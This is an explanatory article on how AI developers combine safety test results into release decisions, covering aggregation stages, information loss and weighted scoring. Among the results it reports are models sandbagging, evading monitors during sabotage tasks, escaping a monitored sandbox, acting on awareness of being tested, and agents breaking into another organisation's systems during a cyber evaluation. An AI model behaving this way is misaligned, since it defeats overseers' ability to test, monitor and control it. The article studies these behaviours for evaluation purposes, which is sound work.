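# When to combine AI safety test results into a single release decision

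## What lies between a safety test and a release decision?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. Before a company releases one, its staff and outside testers run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 takes more than 200 pages to describe the American developer's tests at release, though the release decision itself can be stated in one sentence.

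Aggregation is the step between safety tests and a release decision. It reduces several results to fewer, and eventually to a single number, grade or decision. A developer can do much of this in advance by setting a formula or pass mark to apply to the results. Or the developer can keep the results separate and have people weigh them all. The choice matters because the people who decide can only weigh the information they receive.

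### Three kinds of evidence

Safety test results cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the model's own behaviour. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before it released the model GPT-6 Astra, has a clear example of each.

Capability evidence concerns what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. While working through that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

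Safeguard evidence concerns the measures that guard against misuse of a capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, or checking who gets access. One example is the refusal rate on OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse). Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

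Behaviour evidence concerns what a model does on its own initiative. After AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI built a test with "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the very hard task it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never targeted them.

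Anyone combining these figures must first decide whether a high or low value of each counts as safe. A score of 100% on ExploitBench is a warning, while a refusal rate of 100% would be good news. A low capability score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, so evidence about the model's behaviour can change how much weight the score deserves. Developers therefore check whether a low score comes from a refusal to answer or from deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

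### Safety frameworks

Most leading developers have decided, at least in outline, how they will respond to test results before the results come in. They set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what follows from the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by March 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections. Eight contain conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

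OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most frameworks cover the threats of AI helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

Companies differ more over what happens once a model reaches a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks then require the developer to apply a specified set of safeguards, while others require it to reassess the overall risk with safeguards in place before deciding whether to release the model. The first approach leaves people less to weigh when they make that decision.

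### The five stages

Results merge step by step, from single test runs to a benchmark score, then a finding on one hazard, then a judgement of residual risk, and finally a release decision. Anthropic's results from testing Claude Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risk went through all five stages.

In a test run, the model attempts one task once and gets a mark for the outcome. Testers combine many runs into a benchmark score, usually by a mechanical rule such as an average. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 when Anthropic averaged its results over trials on a virology test that includes images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a much stricter rule for jailbreak attempts that unfold over a conversation. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all *n*.

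The choice of rule for combining results can greatly change how strong a defence looks. On a different test, which hid malicious instructions in material that a model reads while working, OpenAI reported that the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Both rates look high, but if every attack were equally likely to work and independent of the rest, the chance of withstanding 100 attacks in a row would be 0.9623¹⁰⁰, or about 2%, at the lower rate and 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 81%, at the higher one.

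Benchmark scores then inform a finding on one hazard. Anthropic had set a threshold for each of its automated tests on known biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, the threshold was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology test with images, the threshold was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. In a third test, the model had to design DNA that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. To reach the lower of two levels of concern, it had to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens, but it met all five for only one pathogen.

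Anthropic's staff considered these results alongside other evidence instead of adding them up by formula. That evidence included ratings by outside specialists who had tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1's help. The biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. The chemistry experts disagreed sharply. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon, and treated it as though it could. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The model had few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

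Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic assesses it by considering evidence about the model's capabilities together with evidence about its safeguards. The company listed its safeguards against the model helping with known weapons: classifiers that check exchanges in real time, controls on who may bypass them, payments to people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. It judged the remaining catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible". OpenAI separates this evidence into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reads both.

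After judging that a model's risk is low, a developer still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates these two judgments, with a residual risk assessment followed by a step called "Risk Acceptance Determination". METR observed in 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so a developer that takes this step applies its own standard.

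The last stage is the release decision. Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted users, with looser safeguards in those fields. Anthropic also restricted Fable's help with sensitive biology research, although it had found that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, so nobody could have predicted that restriction from the finding alone.

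### Early and late aggregation

At some point in these stages, human judgement takes over from a fixed rule. In early aggregation, a fixed formula or threshold combines the results before decision-makers weigh them. In late aggregation, the results stay separate until decision-makers weigh them together and decide. "Early" and "late" refer to when the results are combined, not when people get involved. If a fixed rule converts the results into a judgement of residual risk, aggregation is early and people get involved near the end. If the rule stops at benchmark scores, people get involved sooner and have far more to weigh.

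In practice, release decisions fall between two extremes. A developer could compute a weighted score from every test and release any model above a set level, or decision-makers could read every transcript. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare Astra's conduct with its predecessor's. No committee could read that many, so even developers that combine results as late as possible have to start by counting. A numerical rule also depends on human judgment, because people choose the tests and the pass marks. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility.

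People also use their judgment after applying a rule. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, a variant without the usual refusals scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Anthropic may well be right, but the case shows that a pass mark does little to determine a decision if the developer can revise its view of the test afterwards. OpenAI openly allows for such judgment. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

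Sometimes judgement comes first and a rule follows. Under OpenAI's original framework, a model received a grade for each risk on a scale from low to critical, and the company could deploy it only if its grades with safeguards in place were medium or below. The grades depended partly on judgement, but their consequences were fixed. OpenAI's 2025 framework still has a rule at this point, which requires a model with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, but people must decide what is sufficient.

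Anthropic, at least, has been relying more on judgement. Earlier versions of its framework emphasised whether a given test could rule a threshold in or out, but since February 2026 the company has put more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Part of the reason is that fewer tests are still hard enough to be useful. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had reached the top of many of the tests with the most objective scoring. The remaining evidence was noisy performance trends and subjective reports from staff who had used the model. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but acknowledged that this conclusion "involves judgment calls".

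*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November 2026 system card for those two models, describes the process bluntly: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz added that this mostly leads to good decisions, and agreed that the newer model had not reached the threshold for new biological weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its answer. That is a fair objection to late aggregation, because outsiders cannot easily check a judgement that has no stated cutoff.

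### Four possible outcomes

A developer has at least four release options, which it can combine. It can release the model in full, limit access to certain users, add safeguards, or delay. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections, and then planned a general release in which only a small group of testers would at first have the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, a restriction that its framework did not require. Split releases had become routine by November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model offered in two forms.

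With four options, a developer needs to know where a model is weak as well as how safe it is overall. Poor resistance to jailbreaks is a reason to build better safeguards, while a dangerous skill that is also useful to defenders may be a reason to limit access.

### Two versions of one model

Suppose a developer has trained two versions of the same model and can release only one. Its staff have reduced the test results to four safety scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The scores cover resistance to biological misuse, resistance to cyber misuse, how reliably the model stays within its instructions, and how easily people can monitor what it does.

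| Safety score (higher is safer) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 95 | 78 |
| Cyber misuse | 90 | 80 |
| Staying within instructions | 92 | 79 |
| Ease of monitoring | 43 | 79 |

Version A is clearly better than version B on three measures and much worse on the fourth, while B is middling on all four. A has the higher simple average, 80 to 79, but a rule that no score may fall below 50 would exclude A and not B.

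OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a real model with a profile like Version A's. GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor and stayed within its authorised limits more reliably, but it was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. It could underperform on evaluations undetected when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it released Astra with additional monitoring.

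The developer with versions A and B might likewise add safeguards to one of them, offer it only to vetted users, or wait. But if it releases one, it still has to choose between them.

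## What information is lost at each step of combination?

A summary loses nothing that a decision needs if every set of results with that summary should lead to the same decision. In the 1920s, the British statistician Ronald Fisher described a closely related property, calling a summary "sufficient" when it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. If the tosses are independent and the coin doesn't change, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of heads and tails adds nothing. If the coin gets bent halfway through, the number of heads is no longer sufficient because the order matters too.

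Whether a summary is sufficient for a release decision also depends on what the developer might do. The imaginary version A, with one score of 43, has the same average as a model that scores 80 on all four measures. A developer that holds back any model with a score below 50 would hold back version A but not the other model, so it cannot rely on the average. The lowest score would be enough to apply that rule, but a developer that might also add safeguards would need to know which measure the score was for, in this case ease of monitoring and not biological misuse.

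One way to measure the harm done by a summary is to count the wrong decisions it causes. Suppose 100 models are all graded "low risk", but the full results would justify releasing 95 of them and delaying five. A committee that sees only the grade will probably release all 100, including the five it should have delayed. If the full results justified releasing all 100, the summary would cause no wrong decisions, however much detail it left out.

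### From a test run to a mark

A model may write tens of thousands of words of reasoning on one task, and the grader reduces all of it to a pass or a fail. A fail can mean that the model lacked the skill, refused, misread the instructions or ran into broken software. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and noticed that the model sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a separate research task, the model chose poorly among possible measures of success. Both observations matter for judging whether the model could do research unsupervised, and METR could not have learned either from a tally of passes.

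Markers also have to decide how to count refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of its attempts. AISI left out the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, the model escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better guide to what might happen if someone got the model past its refusals, while the 16% figure better reflects how often it escaped when simply asked. A reader who sees one figure without being told how refusals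 were counted could easily mistake it for the other.

The most serious loss at this stage is probably any record of what the model thought its situation was. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, as 凤凰网 also reported. A model that behaves well because it expects examiners to be watching could behave worse after release, but it gets the same score as a model that would behave well anywhere.

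Work at OpenAI suggests that testers cannot simply mark a model down to correct for its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A note that "the model suspected a test" therefore leaves out what the model thought the test was about, which seems to matter most.

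Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. That is a serious gap for anyone deciding on a release, because a model with a 43% rate could be either safer or more dangerous in use than in tests.

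### From marks to a benchmark score

If an attack on a safeguard never works in testing, its measured success rate is 0% whether testers tried it 100 times or 10,000 times, but the evidence from 10,000 runs is far stronger. One way to express the difference is to find the highest true success rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is about 3% after 100 runs and 0.03% after 10,000. If people tried the attack a million times after release, those upper bounds would correspond to about 30,000 and 300 successes.

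A weak safeguard can easily pass a short test. If an attack works once in 500 tries on average, testers who make 100 tries have an 82% chance of seeing no success at all. Likewise, when a developer reports that a model "never" did something, as OpenAI did of Astra and its decoy targets, the report needs to include the number of runs.

Even the number of runs can mislead if the runs resemble each other. If testers run each of ten prompts 1,000 times, they have 10,000 runs and learn a lot about how the model responds to those prompts, but little about how it would respond to others. The bound of 0.03% holds only if the runs are independent and similar to how the model will be used. A benchmark score should therefore come with the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of runs.

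Averages also hide whether a model fails occasionally on everything or always on a few things. Two models can each average 97% correct when one has a 3% chance of error on every question and the other always fails the same 3% of questions. If a model must answer a question correctly four times in a row, the first succeeds on about 89% of questions and the second on 97%. If the errors are harmful answers, an attacker who can retry 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting any given one from the first model. The second produces harmful answers to a fixed 3% of questions on the first try, but its developer can find and fix those.

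*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect in current models. It used 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and all five scored 100% under a lenient rule that required only one success in several tries. Under a strict rule that required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

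These were not safety tests, and the questions were harder for the models than a random sample would have been. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so 85.8% is not a general reliability rate. The comparison between the rules is still valid because they score the same models on the same material. The average also doesn't show that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A developer could act on that, for instance by not using a model for tasks that depend on reading a screen.

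### From scores to a finding on one hazard

Many findings depend on whether a score is above or below a threshold. Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded the thresholds on its three virology tests by 0.01, 0.07 and about 0.36. Recording all three results only as "above threshold" discards those margins. The 0.01 margin may be due to chance. If that score, 0.81, were the share of successes in 100 independent runs, chance alone would give it an uncertainty of about 0.08 in each direction.

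Medical statisticians have studied this practice for decades, because doctors often turn a continuous measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, into "high" or "low". Patrick Royston, Douglas Altman and Willi Sauerbrei called it "a bad idea" in the title of their 2006 paper. The psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated in 1983 that splitting a normally distributed measure at its middle reduces its correlation with an outcome to about 80% of its original value, and the share of variation it explains to about 64%. The review *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* likewise equates the loss to discarding a third of the data. It adds that a cut creates unrealistic steps, because patients just above and just below it appear to have very different risks.

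The false step carries over to AI, but the figure of one third does not carry over directly, because it comes from studies that look for a pattern across many patients, while a release decision concerns one model. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a methods review, points out another problem that carries over, which is that nobody can detect a nonlinear relationship with only two groups. Suppose three generations of a model score 0.40, 0.60 and 0.79 on a test with a pass mark of 0.80. The record shows "below" three times, so the fourth model's "above" surprises everyone who saw only the record.

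The choice of cutoff also matters, especially when people make it after seeing the results. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, distinguishes a cutoff at a percentile fixed in advance, which does not bias the analysis, from one picked after trying several on the data. According to the guide, doctors need categories to make decisions, but researchers also use them for analysis, where they are unnecessary.

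There are reasonable defences of cutting. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, a set of recommendations for a large health study, lists among its advantages ease of communication and comparison with earlier work that used the same cut. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of heart patients, argues that when few bad outcomes have occurred, the data may not support a detailed curve, and a cut based on clinical reasoning can be a sensible compromise. AI developers have even less to go on. They have no series of catastrophes from which to learn how much more dangerous a score of 0.87 is than one of 0.81, so a cut may be as much precision as they can defend. But this only justifies using the cut to trigger an action, not discarding the score, which takes only a few characters to report next to the verdict.

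Hazard findings also combine conflicting results. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in deployment. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate security tasks and with dual-use ones, which serve both defenders and attackers, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It handled longer conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. A single misuse grade would be close to "about the same", so the team responsible for surveillance would not learn that it had work to do.

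This step also tends to lose the circumstances of a test. METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR had reached this view by September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release, using an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic later had the chance to edit the text, and METR referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. For Claude Mythos 5, METR had said that its tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do, though it still judged the model likely unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. If a report shortens these findings to "below threshold", readers can't distinguish them from a finding based on exhaustive tests of the final model.

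### From findings to residual risk

A model may rarely give harmful answers either because it does not know them or because it refuses to give them. If knowledge and compliance are unrelated, a model that knows 80% of the answers on a dangerous subject and complies with 5% of requests gives a correct harmful answer 4% of the time. A model that knows 10% of the answers and complies with 40% of requests has the same rate. If a published jailbreak then defeats every refusal, the first model's rate rises to 80% and the second's to 10%.

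For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, called on developers to report test results both with and without safeguards. They demonstrated this on four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. But when Bowen and colleagues reworded the questions as requests from someone trying to build a weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 55% and 45% on the knowledge test. The refusal results alone would not have distinguished o1 from those two. Bowen and colleagues thought that the two less knowledgeable models might be safe even with broad access, while o1 was suitable for controlled access as long as nobody could steal or retrain it.

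The paper describes its demonstration as a proof of concept. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they estimated the underlying knowledge with innocuous-looking questions, and they set arbitrary risk thresholds. Their complaint that most companies reported only one kind of result is out of date for the leading American developers, which now publish some of each. Their argument has become more relevant, because developers now release one model with different sets of safeguards. One test of the model's capabilities covers both of Anthropic's versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but each version needs its own judgement of residual risk. Those judgements can also miss any tendency for safeguards to fail together.

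A label for residual risk also doesn't show whether the estimated risk is high or the estimate is uncertain. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who saw only the new label might think Anthropic had measured worse behaviour in its latest model, and might ask for different safeguards when better evidence was needed.

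The label "low" also rests on claims of very different strength. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its assessment of this risk. One is that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but another is only that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also acknowledges that models may suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. That caveat began in the transcripts of single runs and appears in the full report, but the label omits it.

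### From residual risk to a release decision

By the last stage, almost all the information except the action itself has been lost. Two models can be released on the same day and on the same terms, even if one decision was easy and the other was a close vote. The announcement won't show whether strength on one hazard offset weakness on another. The form of the release does preserve some evidence, because if a developer restricts help with biology, outsiders can infer that it is worried about biology.

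Losing the reasons for a decision causes practical problems later. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it set its cybersecurity filters to block more than necessary and said this was temporary while it worked on reducing false alarms. If the company had recorded only the setting, later staff would not know what would justify relaxing it. They might keep it for years or remove it for the wrong reason.

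### The case for leaving things out

Decision-makers should not receive every result, because much of what a summary discards is noise, and people tend to find meaning in noise. For its review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks. Suppose that a new model is just as good as its predecessor on all 212, and that testers flag every benchmark where it looks worse at the 5% significance level. They should expect about 11 false alarms, and discussing them all would leave a committee less time for real problems.

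Readers' attention is also limited. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the long system card for those models, concentrates on what had changed since earlier models because such documents now appear so often. That is a sensible way to read the card, but it is also a form of aggregation, and it could miss a weakness that was equally bad in each model. Readers will leave out some results even if the developer reports them all, and different readers may leave out different ones.

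Averaging 100 runs cuts random error to a tenth of that in a single run. But a model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias many runs in the same direction, and another 10,000 runs would not remove that bias. A developer can therefore leave out the run-by-run scatter when combining results, but should be much more reluctant to leave out caveats about this kind of bias.

Some of these losses take little effort to prevent. If runs are independent and equally likely to fail, "0 failures in 10,000 runs" keeps all the information the runs provide about the failure rate, which makes it a sufficient summary in Fisher's sense, and it is hardly longer than "0%". Transcripts take much longer to read, but the developer can store them and send a reader back to the few that matter, provided those were kept at the time.

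| Stage | What drops out | Can anyone recover it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | Why the model failed; what it thought the test was for | Partly, from saved transcripts, but not reasoning that the model never wrote down |
| Benchmark score | Number of runs and distinct tasks; whether errors cluster | Yes, if the developer kept the mark for each run |
| Finding on one hazard | Distance from the pass mark; conflicting results; which version testers used | Mostly, from the scores and test records; expert disagreement only if someone wrote it down |
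| Residual risk | Whether low risk comes from weak capability or strong safeguards; how uncertain the estimate is | Yes, if testers ran the model both ways; otherwise they need a copy without safeguards and must test again |
| Release decision | Reasons, dissent and how close the decision was | Only from notes made at the time |

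## When can a single weighted score be trusted?

A composite score is one number computed from several results, usually as a weighted average. It doesn't show which measure was weak, but that does no harm if the developer cares only about the total. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options judged on several measures, provides conditions under which it is reasonable to care only about the total.

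### Scaling, weighting and adding

According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, which advises British civil servants, analysts start with a performance matrix, a table that shows how each option does on each measure. They then check whether one option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If it does, it gets the higher weighted score under any positive weights, so nobody needs to argue about the weights. Neither version A nor version B of the imaginary model dominates the other, so their developer needs more than this check to choose between them.

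The next step is to put the measures on a common scale. Raw results come in different units, such as percentages of requests refused or experts' ratings out of 4, and someone has to decide what counts as 0, what counts as 100, and how the score changes in between. Suppose one improvement cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 10% to 1%, and another cuts it from 1% to 0.1%. On a straight-line scale, the first is worth ten times as much as the second. That is right if each attacker gets one try. But if each attacker gets 100 independent tries, the second is worth more, because it lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%, while the first lowers it from almost 100% to 63%.

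The analyst then gives each measure a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, multiplies each score *v* by its weight, and adds the results:

total = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + *w*₄*v*₄

Version A scored 95 for biological misuse, 90 for cyber misuse, 92 for staying within instructions and 43 for ease of monitoring. Version B scored 78, 80, 79 and 79 in the same categories. With equal weights, the totals are the averages, 80 for A and 79 for B. A developer that releases any model with a total of at least 80 would therefore release A, despite its 43 for ease of monitoring, and hold back B.

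### Conditions for adding

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on the subject, sets out the conditions for adding measures into a single score. The main one is mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* defines this to mean that trade-offs among any subset of the measures do not depend on the values of the others. If this and some technical conditions hold, the measures can be scaled so that their sum ranks the options as the decision-maker would. Bouyssou and Pirlot treat this additive model as central in their introduction to the theory.

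AI safety results can easily break this condition. Suppose a developer has four results: how often a model knows the answer to dangerous questions in biology and in cybersecurity, and how often a jailbreak gets past its safeguards in each field. If *k* is the chance that the model knows an answer, *j* is the chance that the jailbreak works, and attackers ask about both fields equally often, harmful answers are proportional to

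*k*(bio) × *j*(bio) + *k*(cyber) × *j*(cyber)

With *k*(bio) at 0.8 and *k*(cyber) at 0.2, a one-point cut in the biology jailbreak rate reduces risk four times as much as a one-point cut in the cyber rate. If the two values of *k* are swapped, the biology cut reduces risk only a quarter as much as the cyber cut, so no fixed weights for the two safeguards can be right in both cases. The developer can solve this by multiplying knowledge by jailbreak success within each field, then adding the results across fields.

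The condition is stricter when outcomes are uncertain. Keeney and Raiffa showed that a sum of utilities is then valid only if the decision-maker cares how likely each outcome is on each measure, and not which outcomes occur together. Developers do care which failures occur together. Suppose an attacker has to get past both a filter and a monitor, and each fails half the time. The attacker never gets through if the two never fail together, but gets through half the time if they always do. A score that adds one number for the filter to one for the monitor is the same in both cases.

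Each measure's weight also has to reflect how much the difference between its worst and best available scores matters. People are often asked how important a measure is, and Keeney later called doing this without stating the range the most common critical mistake in setting priorities. Monitoring may be very important in general, but if every candidate model scores between 78 and 79 on it, it should hardly affect the choice. Swing weighting takes the range into account. The decision-makers imagine a model with the worst available score on every measure and choose the measure they would most like to raise to its best available score. They give that improvement 100 points and rate the improvements on the other measures against it.

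Suppose the committee for versions A and B gives 100 points to raising monitoring from 43 to 79. It gives 60 to raising biological misuse resistance from 78 to 95, 30 to raising instruction-following from 79 to 92, and 20 to raising cyber misuse resistance from 80 to 90. A scores higher on the last three measures, which are worth 110 points together, so it beats B by 110 to 100 even though the committee cared most about monitoring. If the committee had given the improvement in biological misuse resistance 45 points instead of 60, B would have won.

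In that example, monitoring has 100 of the 210 points, or 48% of the weight. But its swing covers 36 points on the original scale, while the cyber swing covers 10. Dividing each swing's value by its length gives monitoring 26% of the weight per point on the original scale. Both percentages describe the same preferences, but someone who is told only that monitoring has a weight of 48% and applies that to the original scores will choose the wrong version.

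Last, the decision-makers must accept compensation, which means that a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights, a model with three perfect scores could get 20 for monitoring and still total 80. Compensation is reasonable when the measures count similar harms, such as two kinds of fraud. It is much harder to defend for monitoring, because testers partly rely on reading a model's reasoning to judge whether its other results are genuine. A monitoring score of 43 should make them less sure of the 95, the 90 and the 92, but in a weighted sum those three scores offset the 43.

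### How much depends on the weights

If monitoring gets a weight of *w* and the other three measures share the rest equally, B's total is always 79. A's total is 92.3 − 49.3*w*, since its other three scores average 92.3. The totals are equal when *w* is about 27%. With equal weights of 25%, A leads by one point, so a small change of opinion about monitoring's importance could put B ahead.

A developer can also test every possible set of weights. If all sets of positive weights that add up to 100% are equally plausible, A leads in about 61% of them and B in about 39%. Equal weights favour A, but someone with slightly different priorities could reasonably choose B. The Government Analysis Function includes sensitivity analysis, a check of how the result changes when the inputs do, among the last steps of its method. It notes that analysts may then have to repeat the weighting.

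Danielson, in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, writes that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, particularly when they face uncertainty or many criteria. Researchers have therefore developed surrogate weights, which are plausible numbers derived from limited information, such as a ranking of the measures. One common method averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For four measures, this gives weights of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%.

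With surrogate weights, a committee that ranks monitoring first would prefer B by 78.9 to 67.0. If it ranks monitoring second, A wins by 80.0 to 78.6 when biology is first and cyber third, while B wins by 79.4 to 78.1 when cyber is first and biology third. Surrogate weights spare people from inventing percentages, but the committee here would still need to agree on whether biological or cyber misuse comes first, although the two versions differ most on monitoring.

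### Rules that limit compensation

A developer can instead multiply the four scores and take the fourth root, which gives the geometric mean. A then gets 76.3 and B gets 79.0, because a low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income.

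The geometric mean can rank systems differently depending on whether the scores measure safety or risk. Suppose the developer reports risk instead of safety, by subtracting each score from 100. A's risks are then 5, 10, 8 and 57, and B's are 22, 20, 21 and 21. The geometric mean is 12.3 for A and 21.0 for B, so A looks much safer, because its three low risks pull the mean down despite the 57. An arithmetic mean gives the same order either way. Developers report some results as refusal rates and others as attack success rates, so anyone who uses a geometric mean has to check whether a higher number on each measure means safer or riskier.

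A minimum rule uses only each model's worst score, which is 43 for A and 78 for B. High scores can't offset a low one, but the rule also ignores every other score. It would rank a model with 79 on all four measures above one with three scores of 99 and one of 78.

Lexicographic order ranks the measures and uses the second only to break ties on the first. A wins if biology comes first, and B wins if monitoring does. Exact ties are rare, so the first measure almost always decides, even if the difference is only noise. Treating small differences as ties can address this, but it can also create a cycle in which every model loses to another. Suppose biology scores within 5 points of each other count as tied, and monitoring breaks the tie. Three models score 80, 84 and 88 for biology, and 90, 80 and 70 for monitoring. The first beats the second on monitoring, the second beats the third on monitoring,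 and the third beats the first on biology.

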